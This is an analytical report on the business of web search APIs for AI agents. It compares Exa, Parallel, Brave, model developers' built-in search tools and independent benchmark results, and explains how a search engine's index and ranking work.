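Wang and colleagues write that doing search reliably at the scale of agents requires control of the entire system, and that only a few companies have ever built one. Besides crawling, Bryk lists databases designed for very high volumes and years of research on models that match documents to complex queries. He admits that he underestimated the difficulty when he started Exa, and says this is probably why he was willing to try.

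In November 2025, Cui and colleagues reported in the investors' own research that Exa was running 144 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Leading AI labs use tens of thousands, so expensive chips can't be the main obstacle to a competitor, which would find the crawling and accumulated know-how harder to buy.

On Sequoia Capital's podcast, Huang said that for a long time only Google and Bing had covered the whole web, and asked Parallel's Agrawal why a young company could join them. Agrawal answered in part that search companies used to need clicks or large numbers of human raters to learn which results were good. He says expert ratings have become much cheaper to produce, and that feedback from agents is more useful than clicks when the customer is an agent.

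Agrawal also started Parallel without a full index. He describes an index as largely a way of saving time, and Parallel's first product was a research agent that could take minutes, so it could crawl many of the pages it needed after the customer had asked. Its early users worked in insurance, sales and finance, and many of them would otherwise have sent the research overnight to outsourced workers. Those workers used search engines themselves and were far easier to compete with than a search engine. Parallel expanded its index as it took on more customers.

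This is a good reason to back Agrawal, but it doesn't stop others from following him, because any competent team can use cheaper ratings and start with slow research. Exa's investors would answer that starting an index is much easier than matching a good one, and they say customers consistently told them that Exa does best on the hardest queries. An index protects Exa from competitors only to the extent that it produces better results, and customer comments collected by an investor can't settle whether it does.

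### Premise 5: most companies will buy search

The November 2025 study has the best evidence for this premise. Cui and colleagues spoke to more than 30 customers of search APIs, as well as model developers and teams that build search products. They found that a few leading AI companies had developed search in-house, but most organisations expected to rely on outside providers because an index and its supporting systems are expensive and technically complex to maintain.

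The uses they describe fit this explanation. One is sales software that fills in missing details about potential customers, and another is a coding tool that looks up current documentation. Search improves both products but isn't the main thing they offer. Companies commonly buy this kind of supporting service, as online shops do with payment processing.

The sample is weaker evidence than it sounds, though, because people who already pay for a search API are bound to favour buying. The study also doesn't report how many interviewees held each view. The same customers saw little difference between the leading providers, which supports the opposing case.

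Cui and colleagues make an exception for organisations that operate at massive scale, but that exception could cover most searches if a handful of AI labs, which can afford to build their own search, run most of the world's agents. Huang asked Agrawal about the view that the labs will own search because they already crawl the web to train their models. Agrawal answered that a training crawl is not much use for a fresh index. He said labs skip slow pages that yield little text for the computing they consume, while Parallel particularly wants pages that models haven't learned. But he agreed that the labs have good reason to offer excellent search, and when it came to whether they would build or buy it, he said "we will see". He had no lab partnership to announce beyond the Google Cloud deal.

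### From the premises to a large company

In 2025 Lightspeed argued that search was changing from a site people visit into infrastructure built into millions of products, whose users would never notice it. Providers would charge for each use instead of selling advertising, and the most valuable search companies might never display a page of results. Bryk expects that by the early 2030s search for agents will be a larger business than Google's search advertising is today.

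If all five premises are true, there will be many searches and outside suppliers will handle a large share of them, but none of the premises is about price. Agrawal, who used to build advertising systems, points out that Google loses money on most queries and makes it back on a few valuable ones, such as shopping. A provider that charges the same small fee for every search gives up the extra revenue from the valuable ones. The investors come closest to evidence on price in the study by Cui and colleagues, who say customers are willing to pay for high-quality research. They expect deep research, in which an agent spends minutes gathering and combining sources, to become the dominant and "most monetizable" kind of search. To show what such work is worth, they cite BrowseComp, OpenAI's set of 1,266 questions whose answers are scattered across the web. Human experts solve only about a quarter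 of them within two hours.

The investors' views on how many companies will succeed have also changed. Lightspeed predicted "many winners" in 2025, and Cui and colleagues thought there could be many providers, each strong in different areas. By May 2026, Lightspeed was writing that Google had won the first search war and that Exa was positioned to win the next. Kleiner Perkins, which invested in Google in 1999, made a similar comparison when it backed Parallel in November 2025. A company could easily be worth more than $2.2 billion in a market with many winners, but it would be unlikely to become another Google.

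### Where the backers of Exa and Parallel differ

The search providers differ most clearly in what they sell. Sacra's *Exa* describes Exa as strongest when customers want many raw results and full pages to process themselves, and says providers like Parallel can be stronger at research and synthesis. One business built on Exa runs 5,000 searches a day and gets back 50,000 to 100,000 results. The business's own language models then check the full text of the pages and turn them into data. Parallel's Task API would do much of that reading for the customer.

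Who earns the money depends on whether a search company sells raw results or finished research. A company that sells raw results earns a fee for the search, and the customer pays a model developer to process the results. A company that sells finished research can charge for the hours of work it saves, but it has to pay for the processing.

In a November 2025 study, Andreessen Horowitz expected finished research to earn the most and named Parallel as a supplier of it. Six months later the firm led Exa's funding round and praised Exa's low latency and its results on hard queries. The two positions are compatible because Exa also sells finished research. Its Websets product lets people compile researched lists without writing code, and Sacra reports that Ecosia, a search engine for the public, sends its harder queries to Exa and gets back a summarised answer with sources. Still, the investors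 don't seem to know which form of search will pay best, and Exa and Parallel are hedging by selling both.

They reached that position from opposite directions. Agrawal says Parallel ignored latency for its first couple of years to focus on quality and cost, whereas Exa's backers count speed among its main attractions. Parallel has since moved into both uses that Andreessen Horowitz gave as examples of Exa's market. In July 2026 it published a guide to building a voice agent with its fastest search, and in October it featured a customer that investigates fraud and compliance risks.

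Exa's backers base their case mostly on adoption by developers and coding agents, and they quote a customer who calls Exa the default way to give agents web search. Sequoia puts more weight on background agents in ordinary industries such as insurance and finance. Index Ventures, an early backer of Parallel, writes that its 2024 investment memo had pages of notes on Agrawal and his team but very little on the product, market or business model, because the firm wasn't sure it knew any of that.

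## The case that search becomes a commodity or a feature of the model

Exa could make little money even if agents search as much as its investors expect. Search might become a commodity, with providers selling much the same thing, customers switching freely, and prices falling towards cost. Exa would then get plenty of searches but earn very little on each. Alternatively, the model developers might offer search inside their own services, so that most developers never choose a search provider. Exa might then keep a decent price, but few searches would reach it.

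### Why search may become a commodity

Search providers are unusually easy to replace because customers have no data to move, as they would when changing databases. A language model can also read one provider's passages about as well as another's, whereas ordinary programs tend to break when the format of their input changes. So a rival with similar results and a lower price can win a customer quickly, and the existing provider has to match the price.

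Andreessen Horowitz's own study of November 2025 offers some evidence that search is becoming a commodity. The customers Cui and colleagues interviewed saw "bounded early product differentiation" among the top providers, meaning that the products differed only a little. Most providers competed on speed, price and ease of integration, and one large customer said their ranking was constantly shifting. Cui and colleagues think the products are alike partly because engineering ideas now spread so fast, often through open-source code, that providers settle on the same methods. Sacra sees a related risk for Exa, which matches queries to pages using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. As open-source embedding models improve, competitors can do the same.

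Cloudflare, whose network delivers and protects websites, has made switching almost effortless. In July 2026 Cloudflare's *Web Search*, a page of its documentation, still told developers that its gateway for AI services had no common interface for search providers. On 2 October the company launched one, according to Cloudflare's *Introducing Web Search API* (2026), with a choice of Exa, Linkup and Ceramic.ai. The sample request asks for things to do in Salt Lake City in autumn. Besides the query and the number of results, it contains this line:

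```
"provider": "ceramic"
```

To put the same question to Exa, the developer changes the line to:

```
"provider": "exa"
```

Cloudflare still handles the billing and charges each provider's list price, so a developer can try all three in an hour and compare what they cost.

OpenRouter has also given its users more choice. An Exa customer story, *OpenRouter powers model-agnostic web search with Exa's semantic search*, describes Exa as the sole search engine behind OpenRouter's new web plugin, which served more than 400 models. By December 2026, users could pick Exa, Firecrawl, Parallel, Perplexity or the model developer's own search with a single setting. Some providers give searches away to attract users. Nous Research's *Web Search & Extract*, the documentation for an open-source agent, lists Parallel and Keenable among the services that work without an account and charge only those who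 sign up.

Microsoft has also become a more direct competitor. On 17 November it opened Web IQ, previously limited to selected large customers, to every customer of its Azure cloud with "new, lower pricing", according to Microsoft's *What's new with Web IQ* (2026). Microsoft charges $7 per 1,000 web searches. Exa costs the same through Vercel, a hosting company that sells search alongside models, according to Vercel's *Exa Search*. Microsoft needs the Bing index for its own products anyway, so it can probably accept a lower margin than a start-up can.

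Falling prices would hurt Exa badly because so many of its costs are fixed. To use invented figures, suppose a provider spends $50 million a year on crawling and machines, plus $1 for every 1,000 searches. It would break even at about 8 billion searches a year if it charged $7 per 1,000, but would need 25 billion if it charged $3. Growing demand therefore might not rescue a provider in a price war. If smaller providers can't cover their fixed costs, some will close or sell, and the survivors may be able to raise prices again.

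### Why a provider might keep its price

Changing the provider's name also changes how much text the model receives. On OpenRouter, Exa sets the amount returned from each page, typically 2,000 to 4,000 characters per result, while Parallel returns up to 1,500 by default. At roughly four characters per token, five results come to about 2,500 to 5,000 tokens from Exa and fewer than 1,900 from Parallel.

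Those tokens can cost more than the search. OpenAI charges $8 per million input tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, so reading Exa's passages would cost 2 to 4 cents and reading Parallel's at most 1.5 cents. The search costs 0.7 cents at Exa's list price. With a cheaper model such as GPT-6.2 Sol, the reading costs a quarter as much, which still roughly equals or exceeds the search fee. A provider that returns the right facts in half the text could charge more per search and still cost the customer less overall. Providers can therefore compete on token use as well as price, but Exa isn't the only one doing so. Microsoft markets Web IQ by claiming quality comparable to its rivals' with about half the tokens.

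Testing also slows switching. The developers of a legal research tool can change search provider in a minute, but they then have to check that the tool still retrieves the right judgments. According to Cui and colleagues, some companies run carefully built internal tests, while others just try a few queries. Companies that test carefully will be harder to win over with a small discount. Cui and colleagues also saw some providers pulling ahead, especially in deep research, and thought that early design choices could grow into bigger differences. They called the differentiation between providers "early" as well as "bounded", and their interviews are a year old.

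List prices haven't collapsed so far. Syftly's *Best web search API for AI agents*, a price comparison, listed Exa at $7 per 1,000 searches in June 2026, the same price as on Vercel. But list prices are weak evidence, since large customers usually negotiate unpublished discounts.

A seller of something unique can raise its price. Elon Musk's xAI used to charge $5 per 1,000 searches when models searched posts on X. From 21 September 2026 it charges $5 per 1,000 posts returned, OpenRouter reports, so a search that returns ten posts costs 5 cents instead of half a cent. Developers who need posts from X have few alternatives. Exa mostly sells access to public pages that others can also crawl, so its pricing power has to come from finding the right pages.

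### How search becomes a feature of the model

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Alibaba all offer developers built-in search tools. Anthropic's *Web search tool* explains how one works, using the example of a question about when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born. The developer includes the search tool in the request to the model. Claude decides to search and writes the query "claude shannon birth date". Anthropic's servers run the search and pass the results to the model, which can search again or answer with citations. The developer doesn't need an account with a search company or code to fetch or clean pages.

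The tool can also fix some faults in ordinary search results. In its newer versions, Claude writes a short program to filter the results before reading them. If a user wants one price and the search returns ten long pages of product listings, most of the text never reaches the model. Exa and Parallel sell developers a similar reduction in token use.

Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 searches, plus the usual price of the tokens that the results add, and OpenAI charges the same for its current tool. Google includes 5,000 free searches a month with its Gemini 3 models, then charges $14 per 1,000. All three paid rates are higher than Exa's $7 per 1,000, so these companies are competing on convenience rather than price. A developer with a small product may well prefer paying a few extra dollars a month to comparing nine search companies, and may pay nothing with Google's free allowance.

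Companies that sell models could also afford to charge much less for search. When OpenAI charges for web search on two of its older, smaller models, it assumes that each search adds 8,000 tokens. If a search adds that many tokens on GPT-6.2 Astra, the customer pays 6.4 cents for the tokens and 1 cent for the search. OpenAI could drop the search fee and keep more than four-fifths of that revenue, though it would still have to pay for running the search. Exa can't do this because it has no model to sell. OpenAI would also earn the token revenue when its models use Exa's results, so it doesn't need to drive Exa out, but free search would be a cheap way to keep developers on its models.

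OpenRouter lets developers choose a search provider, but by default it uses the model developer's own search where there is one, and Exa otherwise. So a developer who calls Claude or a recent GPT model through OpenRouter and keeps the default sends no searches to Exa, even though OpenRouter is one of Exa's best-known customers. The exception is Gemini, whose searches go to Exa unless the developer asks for Google. OpenRouter doesn't explain why, but Google's higher price may be one reason.

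### Where the built-in tools get their results

Google's Gemini app uses the company's own search index and part of its search ranking. Elizabeth Reid, who runs Google Search, confirmed this in testimony that the Justice Department submitted in its antitrust case against Google.

Anthropic buys at least some of its search. Willison (2025), a software developer, reported in *Anthropic Trust Center* that Anthropic had added Brave to its list of subprocessors, the outside companies that handle its customers' data. Willison also asked Claude to search for pelican facts and got exactly the same ten results that Brave gave for that query. A copy of the list kept by ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies, still included Brave in July 2026. This evidence is better than the press reports about Brave and Anthropic.

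The same list now has a second company under web search, TurboPuffer, which makes a database for searching large collections of text. Anthropic added it on 6 May 2026, two weeks before Exa's raise, and hasn't explained what it uses the database for, according to Xponent21's *What is turbopuffer?*. Anthropic might be storing web pages there as the start of its own index, or only using it to sort results from Brave.

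OpenAI mixes its own index with outside sources, at least in ChatGPT. In *ChatGPT built its own search index*, Rudzki examined the data that ChatGPT's servers send to a user's browser. For two months from 21 May 2026, the data included a label for each result's source. One of the four labels was Labrador, OpenAI's internal name for its index, and the other three were services that copy search engines' result pages. Rudzki counts at least eight outside sources in all, among them Yelp, TripAdvisor and Microsoft's Web IQ. Rudzki's employer, Peec AI, sells monitoring of AI search and so benefits from interest in the subject, but Microsoft also names ChatGPT as a user of Web IQ. Developers who use OpenAI's search tool may not get the same mix as ChatGPT's users.

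OpenAI is finding it hard to do without outside suppliers. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, testified in the Google case that the company had begun its index in 2023 and hoped to answer 80% of queries from it by the end of that year. According to the Justice Department's excerpt, he said OpenAI hadn't got there and was "far, far earlier in the journey". He also said that even with all of Google's index data, OpenAI would need at least five years to find out whether it could answer every query by itself. But OpenAI keeps trying, and in August 2026 Rudzki found an experiment running in 8% of chats that, judging by its name, gave OpenAI's own index priority over copied search results for shopping.

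| Model developer | Price per 1,000 searches, late 2026 | Known sources of results |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $10, plus tokens | Brave; TurboPuffer in an unknown role |
| OpenAI | $10, plus tokens | In ChatGPT: its own index, Microsoft, copied search results and others |
| Google | $14 after 5,000 free searches a month (August price) | Google's index |

Model developers are customers as well as competitors, which is a fair point in Exa's favor. Microsoft's *Grounding at scale* claims that the company's search already supplies most of the world's major AI assistants. But neither Exa nor Parallel appears on Anthropic's list or among the suppliers that Rudzki identified. The largest publicly visible contracts have gone to Brave and Microsoft, which built their indexes for people first.

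Supplying a model developer may also pay less than it seems. When Anthropic began selling search to developers in May 2025 at $10 per 1,000 searches, Willison (2025) compared this with Brave's prices of $3, $5 or $9, depending on the use. If Anthropic paid Brave's list prices, it would have kept $1 to $7 per 1,000 searches, and a customer of that size presumably gets a discount. Anthropic also decides when to replace Brave, and most developers who use Claude's search wouldn't notice.

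If search becomes a commodity, model developers are less likely to build their own. OpenAI has less reason to spend years building an index if several companies sell equally good results for very little. Rudzki quotes Turley complaining of "significant quality issues" with suppliers other than Google, which suggests that OpenAI started its index because the results on sale weren't good enough. A provider that fixed those issues might sell to OpenAI, though it would then depend heavily on one customer.

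### What built-in search leaves to independent providers

Independent providers are most useful to developers who want to change models. A company might use Claude for difficult work and a cheaper model for routine work, and drop either when something better comes out. If it relies on the models' built-in search tools, its results change with each model. Anthropic also encrypts the text its tool retrieves. The developer sees each page's address, title and date, and short quotations in the answer, but can't pass the full passages to another company's model or save them in a database. Such a tool is nearly useless to a business that wants to process thousands of raw results with its own models.

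Some models have no built-in search. In July 2026, Cloudflare listed models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax that could search through its gateway only with an outside tool. The more work companies move to such models, the more they will need providers like Exa. This may be the best reason to doubt that model developers will take over the whole search market.

Cost control is another reason to use an independent provider. When the model's owner runs the searches, the developer may not know how many there will be. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 3.x Search Grounding*, one customer reports sending fewer than 500 prompts and being charged for well over 5,000 searches, with no way to see how many each prompt caused. Beyond the free allowance, ten searches add 14 cents to the cost of a prompt. Anthropic lets developers set a maximum, but OpenRouter says the other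 built-in search tools it offers do not. A developer who connects Exa separately can count the searches and limit them.

Independent providers also promise more control over sources. Harvey's president gave this as a reason for using Parallel, but the gap between independent providers and model companies' built-in search has narrowed. Anthropic lets developers restrict a search to chosen websites or block others, though not both in one request, and set a location to get local results. Developers still can't change how the allowed pages rank or decide how much of each one to extract. These limits will matter more to a law firm's research tool than to a shopping assistant.

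Competition from OpenAI and Microsoft also weakens the case for specialised indexes. An index built only for company records or program code can store details that a general one leaves out, and Turley estimated that just over half of what people want from ChatGPT depends on rare, "long-tail" queries. But OpenAI is going after the same queries. Rudzki found separate ChatGPT indexes for law, medicine, finance, news and scientific papers, among others. Microsoft supplies data on more than 200 million places and, in a limited trial, 40 billion offers from online shops. An independent provider will probably need to specialise in something that doesn't interest the larger companies, or do it much better than they do.

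### Clouds that buy a provider

Cloud companies could also absorb search. Nebius, Tavily's new owner, doesn't need to make a profit on search if low search prices bring in customers who rent its computing power. Those customers get one bill and one contract, and Exa has to compete with a product whose owner can subsidise it.

Nebius doesn't seem to have done this yet. Four months after the purchase was announced, Syftly still listed Tavily at $8 per 1,000 searches, slightly more than Exa. A cloud company that owns a search provider also has to decide whether to keep selling to customers of other clouds. It would lose much of the business it bought if it stopped, but otherwise the provider competes much as it did before, with a richer owner.

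Microsoft tried tying search to its own platform, then changed course. The service that replaced the Bing API didn't let developers use its output directly in other programs, according to Microsoft's *Grounding with Bing*. In a developer's review, *Web search for your agents with Microsoft Web IQ*, Baeke (2026) complains that this left little room for agents that ran elsewhere. Web IQ works with any model and any software, and Baeke expects it to make a real difference. Microsoft evidently decided that enough customers want search separately from the rest of its platform. That decision supports the investors' view that such a market exists, but it also gives Exa a large competitor.

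### Evidence that would favour each side

Cloudflare is well placed to test the commodity argument because its customers can switch between Exa and Linkup by changing one word, and they pay list price for either. Syftly put Linkup's price at $5 per 1,000 searches and Exa's at $7. If most customers choose Exa and stay with it, they think its results are worth the extra money. If they move to whichever provider is cheapest, the commodity argument is right at least for simple search. Cloudflare hasn't published how usage divides between the two, and its service is only two months old.

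The renewal terms of Exa's large contracts would be even better evidence. A coding company that sends hundreds of millions of searches has a strong reason to test rivals and bargain hard. If such customers try Web IQ and still renew with Exa at steady prices, Exa has something that is hard to copy, but if they renew only after deep discounts, it probably doesn't.

The most useful figure for judging whether models will absorb search would be the number of developers who pay for outside search when their model already has its own. OpenRouter could work this out from the customers who override its default. The case for absorption would be stronger if OpenAI or Anthropic offered a free built-in search tool, or if Anthropic removed Brave from its list of suppliers. A leading model developer choosing Exa or Parallel to supply its built-in search would be strong evidence against absorption, especially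 if the developer had first tried to build its own index.

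## Whether owning an index gives better results

Independent tests since May don't show that companies with their own index consistently give agents better results. Exa responds to the commodity argument by saying that it runs a whole search engine while most of its rivals borrow one, and Bryk wrote in May that wrappers can't compete on quality, latency or cost. Owning an index does let Exa change things that a wrapper can't.

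### How an engine like Exa's works

Most of a search engine's work happens before anyone searches. The crawler starts with a queue of addresses, visits each one and adds the links it finds to the queue. A parser then removes menus and other clutter and keeps the text. Bryk (2025) reported in *Introducing Exa 2.0* that Exa was crawling and parsing tens of billions of pages by October 2025.

A search engine's crawler has to revisit pages because they change. Visiting every page in an index of 100 billion once a day would take more than a million visits a second, so the engine has to predict which pages have changed. Cui and colleagues report that Valyu, another search start-up, uses a trained model to make this prediction, as Tavily does. Bryk wrote that Exa refreshes its pages "every minute", which presumably means that it revisits some of them each minute.

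Next, an embedding model turns each page into its list of numbers. According to Sacra, Exa trains its model on next-link prediction, which means predicting which page a piece of text links to. People often describe a page just before they link to it, so the web contains many descriptions already paired with pages. Exa trained the 2025 version for over a month on its 144 Nvidia chips.

When a query arrives, the engine makes an embedding of it too and looks for pages whose numbers point in a similar direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

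**similarity(q, p) = (q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ) ÷ (|q| × |p|)**

Here q is the query's list of numbers, p is the page's, and |q| is the length of q, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Two lists that point the same way score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but a simplified one for the earlier query, "Prefect 3 documentation, mark a function as producing an asset", could be (2, 1, 2). The right documentation page could have the embedding (2, 2, 1). Multiplying the numbers in pairs and adding the results gives 4 + 2 + 2 = 8. Each embedding's length, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, is 3, so the similarity is 8 ÷ (3 × 3), or 0.89. The table adds two other pages and a keyword score for each, all with invented numbers.

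| Page | Embedding | Similarity | Keyword score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefect 3 documentation on assets | (2, 2, 1) | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Prefect 2 tutorial on saving a function's output | (3, 2, 6) | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Article on prefects in French government | (2, 1, −2) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

Ranking by meaning alone puts the outdated tutorial first, because it covers nearly the same subject and embeddings are poor at telling version 2 from version 3. Matching the exact words corrects this. BM25, a common formula for doing so, scores a page by the query words it contains, giving more weight to rare words and adjusting for the page's length. Exa's *Researching at the frontier of web search*, a list of its engineering articles, includes one on running BM25 over billions of documents in half the memory. The simplest way to combine the two scores is to average them.

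Comparing the query with all 100 billion pages would take far too long, so engines group similar embeddings into clusters beforehand. With a million clusters of 100,000 pages each, the engine can compare the query with the million cluster centres and then search only the closest 100 clusters. That takes about 11 million comparisons instead of 100 billion, but it misses any good page in another cluster. Engineers call this approximate nearest-neighbour search. Bryk lists new clustering methods among the changes that made Exa 2.0 fast.

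Slower, more accurate models then rank the remaining pages. Exa's search types differ mainly in how much computing they use from this point on. Exa Lite, the cheapest, searches the same index as the standard Auto type but uses less computing to find candidates, rank them and extract text, according to *Exa 3.0 Search API Tops Perplexity, Brave and Parallel on 8 Benchmarks* (Sutter, 2026). Exa Deep reads its first results and searches again, which typically took 3.5 seconds in 2025.

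Finally, the engine extracts passages. It used to choose them page by page, but since Exa 3.0, released on 19 October 2026, it chooses across all the results at once, gives better pages more space and drops repeated information. If five news reports give the same price for a takeover, the agent needs to read it only once. Exa says these "Dynamic Highlights" use 95% fewer tokens than the full pages. Exa 3.0 also has a larger embedding model and billions of new documents, including flights, events and weather.

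### What a wrapper can't control

Suppose a wrapper gets 20 pages back from its supplier. It can reorder them, remove spam, fetch their text and extract passages with its own models. It can also reword the query or merge lists from several engines. But if its supplier ranked the best page 40th, or never crawled it, reordering those 20 pages won't surface it.

A company that relies on a supplier's index can't make the supplier revisit a page sooner, correct a wrong publication date in the index, or train the supplier's embedding model on program code, as Exa has done with its own. It also has to wait for the supplier's reply before starting its own processing.

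Customers often can't tell whether a provider is a wrapper around another search engine. *NEEDLE*, a paper by Gusev, Petri and Styskin of Keenable, describes a test that checks whether two providers return the same irrelevant pages. Two good engines should often return the same relevant pages, but they are unlikely to return the same irrelevant ones if they work independently. For the misspelt query "who is bloemendhal in football", two systems returned the same five irrelevant pages, including one on a suburb in Sri Lanka. Other engines found footballers named Bloemendal.

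By Keenable's measurements, Brave's results overlapped 89% with You.com's and 76% with Parallel's, while Keenable's own overlapped 2% to 8% with any other provider's. The overlap with Parallel is surprising because Parallel says it has its own index. Keenable competes with all these companies, and Parallel may use Brave only to supplement its own pages. But if the figures are even roughly right, some of the strongest providers combine their own index with someone else's, and Bryk's division between search engines and wrappers is too simple.

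### How large the indexes are

By October 2026 Exa was tracking over 2 trillion web addresses, up from over 500 billion in May. It was serving 100 billion pages, so it could return a page for about one in twenty of the addresses it tracked.

The number of addresses Exa tracks quadrupled in five months, but the number of pages it serves grew much more slowly. Keenable's *The Exa comparison rested on one homepage claim* (2026), which Keenable's own research software compiled in August, found that Exa had earlier claimed 80 billion documents on its homepage. By August Exa was claiming 100 billion documents and 1.4 trillion addresses. The October release gave the same 100 billion, even though it added 1.27 billion product listings and more than 211 million local businesses, according to TrustList's *Exa 3.0* (2026). The additions make up less than 2% of the total, so they could be too small to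 change the rounded figure.

| Engine | Claimed size | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Exa (October 2026) | Over 2 trillion | Addresses tracked |
| Exa (October 2026) | 100 billion | Pages served |
| Keenable (August 2026) | More than 100 billion | Documents |
| Brave | More than 40 billion | Pages |
| Octen | "Trillion-scale" | Unclear |

The claim for Octen, a newer provider, comes from BriefGlance's *Octen Debuts Ultra-Fast Search API to Power the AI Agent Era*, which closely follows the company's publicity. All the figures in the table come from the companies themselves.

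### The providers' own tests

Exa published its broadest comparison alongside Exa 3.0. It built one agent on GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, and connected it in turn to Exa, Perplexity, Brave and Parallel. For each provider, it used the highest-scoring product that answers in a single step. The agent could search for up to 25 rounds per question and received ten results per search. Sutter reports that Exa came first on all eight benchmarks.

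Some of these leads are tiny. On BrowseComp, OpenAI's set of questions about hard-to-find facts, Exa scored 91.8%, 0.3 points above Perplexity. If Exa used all 1,266 questions, it got about four more right than Perplexity, a difference that chance could easily explain. Exa also led by less than 1.5 points on two other tests, DeepSearchQA and WideSearch.

Exa's clearest leads were on ATLAS, where it scored 42.0% against Perplexity's 37.2%, and on WebCode, where it led by 5.6 points. Exa published both tests. A company naturally writes tests for the searches it cares about and then improves its engine on the same kinds of search, so even honest results are weak evidence about what other customers would get.

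Parallel's tests favour its own product. In November 2025, it reported BrowseComp scores of 58% for itself, 29% for Exa, 23% for Tavily and 22% for Perplexity. Parallel (2026) ran another comparison in September with only 50 questions, so even a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. The agents using Parallel, Exa and Tavily could search and extract pages, while the one using Perplexity could only search.

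Keenable's test, NEEDLE, is more informative because it evaluates the search results directly, without an agent. It draws new queries every hour or day from news, company filings, scientific papers, court opinions and the logs of real agents. It then merges the best results from all the engines into one ideal list and measures how close each engine comes to it. Over seven days, Keenable reached 75% of the ideal, Exa 74%, Perplexity 59% and Google, through Serper, 53%.

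That is good evidence for Exa, since it comes from a competitor and compares Exa directly with Google's results. But Keenable may have tuned its engine to its own test. On the test's searches for a specific scientific paper, Keenable went from 10 points behind Google on 9 July to 33 points ahead on 18 August. If the improvement is real, it shows how much a company can do with an index it controls. It also suggests that others can catch up with Exa quickly, because Keenable had started its first index only about six months earlier.

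### Independent tests

On 18 August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks AI products, published a comparison of seven search providers. The firm ran the same agent, built on GPT-5.6 Luna, changing only the search provider. The agent could search or open pages for up to 25 turns per task. Each provider's score is the average of three tests: BrowseComp, DeepSearchQA (whose answers are lists), and a private set of 600 factual questions.

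The model scored 33 without search and at least 65 with any of the providers. The best score at launch was 75, so the choice of provider mattered much less than having search. The table also includes some products that Artificial Analysis tested later in August and in September. The last column combines what the companies say about their indexes with Keenable's overlap figures.

| Product | Score | Source of results |
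|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (medium) | 80 | Reportedly building its own index |
| Octen (highlights) | 77 | Claims its own index |
| Parallel (advanced) | 75 | Own index, with results that overlap Brave's |
| Brave (LLM Context) | 75 | Own index |
| Exa (auto) | 74 | Own index |
| You.com (highlights) | 74 | Unclear, with results that overlap Brave's |
| Firecrawl | 73 | Unclear |
| Keenable (pro) | 67 | Own index |
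| Tavily (basic) | 66 | Disputed |
| Brave (ordinary web search) | 65 | Own index |
| No search | 33 | None |

Companies that own an index did not clearly score higher here than those that may not. You.com matched Exa, and Firecrawl was one point behind. Index size doesn't explain the ranking either, since Exa and Keenable each claim about 100 billion documents but scored 74 and 67.

Brave's two products presumably search the same index, yet the one that prepares text for language models scored ten points higher. You.com gained six points when it returned longer "highlights" instead of short excerpts. These gains are comparable to the whole gap between the best and worst providers at launch. So how a provider selects and presents text can matter as much as the index it searches, and a wrapper can do that part well.

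The ranking also changes fast. Parallel announced in August that it ranked first in this comparison "on every dimension", though Artificial Analysis had given Keenable the shortest time per task. By the end of the month, three versions of Perplexity's search scored higher than Parallel. The top score reached 83 by 19 November and 86 by 27 November. Keenable now says on its website that its latest version ranks first. If that is true, the result supports Bryk's view that a company gains from owning its index, but undermines the investors' claim that few others can build one. Exa's score of 74 dates from before Exa 3.0, which may well score higher.

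The case for owning an index is stronger on speed. Keenable's fast search took 0.34 seconds on average and Parallel's took 0.51. But Exa's "fast" search took 0.91 seconds in the same test, though Exa had advertised under 0.35 seconds at launch. The methods differ, because Exa's advertised figure was a median measured from Oregon. Exa also cost more than some rivals. At August's list prices, including the model's tokens, 1,000 tasks cost about $127 with Exa's standard search, $84 with Parallel's advanced search and $75 with Firecrawl.

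Exa did badly in one test of recent news, which used 300 private questions. One model extracted answers from the search results and another graded them. Exa's quickest search type scored 80%, according to Hugging Face's *Exa (type=instant)*, while Firecrawl scored 95.3%, according to Hugging Face's *Firecrawl (default)*. That gap is too large to be chance, but the test compared Exa's quickest option with Firecrawl's standard one, and Firecrawl had the slowest search in the August comparison by Artificial Analysis.

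### Equal accuracy, unequal evidence

Tests that report only the share of correct answers can miss large differences in the evidence the agent received. To examine this, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) built one agent on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* and gave it search results from Brave, Tavily or Firecrawl. Each search returned up to ten results, each with a title, a URL and a short excerpt. The agent could then answer, search again or open a page, for up to ten rounds. Jina Reader, an outside service, fetched all the pages, so differences in page extraction didn't affect the comparison.

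The two researchers used 100 of the 254 questions in SealQA-Hard, which are questions for which ordinary search results conflict or don't help. The sample had the same mix of topics, and of stable and changing facts, as the full set. They ran the three providers one after another on 17 May 2026, three days before Exa announced its raise. Another model, Kimi-K2.6, then checked each result for evidence of the correct answer. One of the researchers reviewed 180 of its judgments and agreed with 94% of those that were clear either way.

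| | Brave | Tavily | Firecrawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 100 | 25 | 25 | 26 |
| Questions with evidence in the search results | 30 | 16 | 16 |
| Questions with evidence only on an opened page | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Share of supporting results ranked first | 13% | 50% | 13% |
| Questions for which the agent tried to open a page | 65 | 76 | 81 |
| Average tokens of search results per question | 8,968 | 5,928 | 3,028 |
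| Average tokens in total per question | 59,627 | 54,156 | 57,979 |

The providers look equal on accuracy, though with 100 questions the true difference could be nine or ten points in either direction. Brave's search results supported the correct answer for almost twice as many questions as Tavily's or Firecrawl's, perhaps partly because Brave sent about three times as much text as Firecrawl. Per 1,000 tokens of results, Firecrawl supported more questions than Brave did. When Tavily's results contained evidence, the top result had it half the time, which suits an agent that opens only the top page.

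Brave's extra evidence didn't lead to more correct answers, partly because the agent often overlooked it. One question was how many times the singer Blake Shelton won *The Voice* as a coach between 2015 and his departure in 2023. One of Brave's excerpts listed the five seasons he won in that period, but others gave his career total of nine, and the agent answered nine. With each provider, the agent gave more than 50 wrong answers even though the text of the right answer appeared in what it had retrieved.

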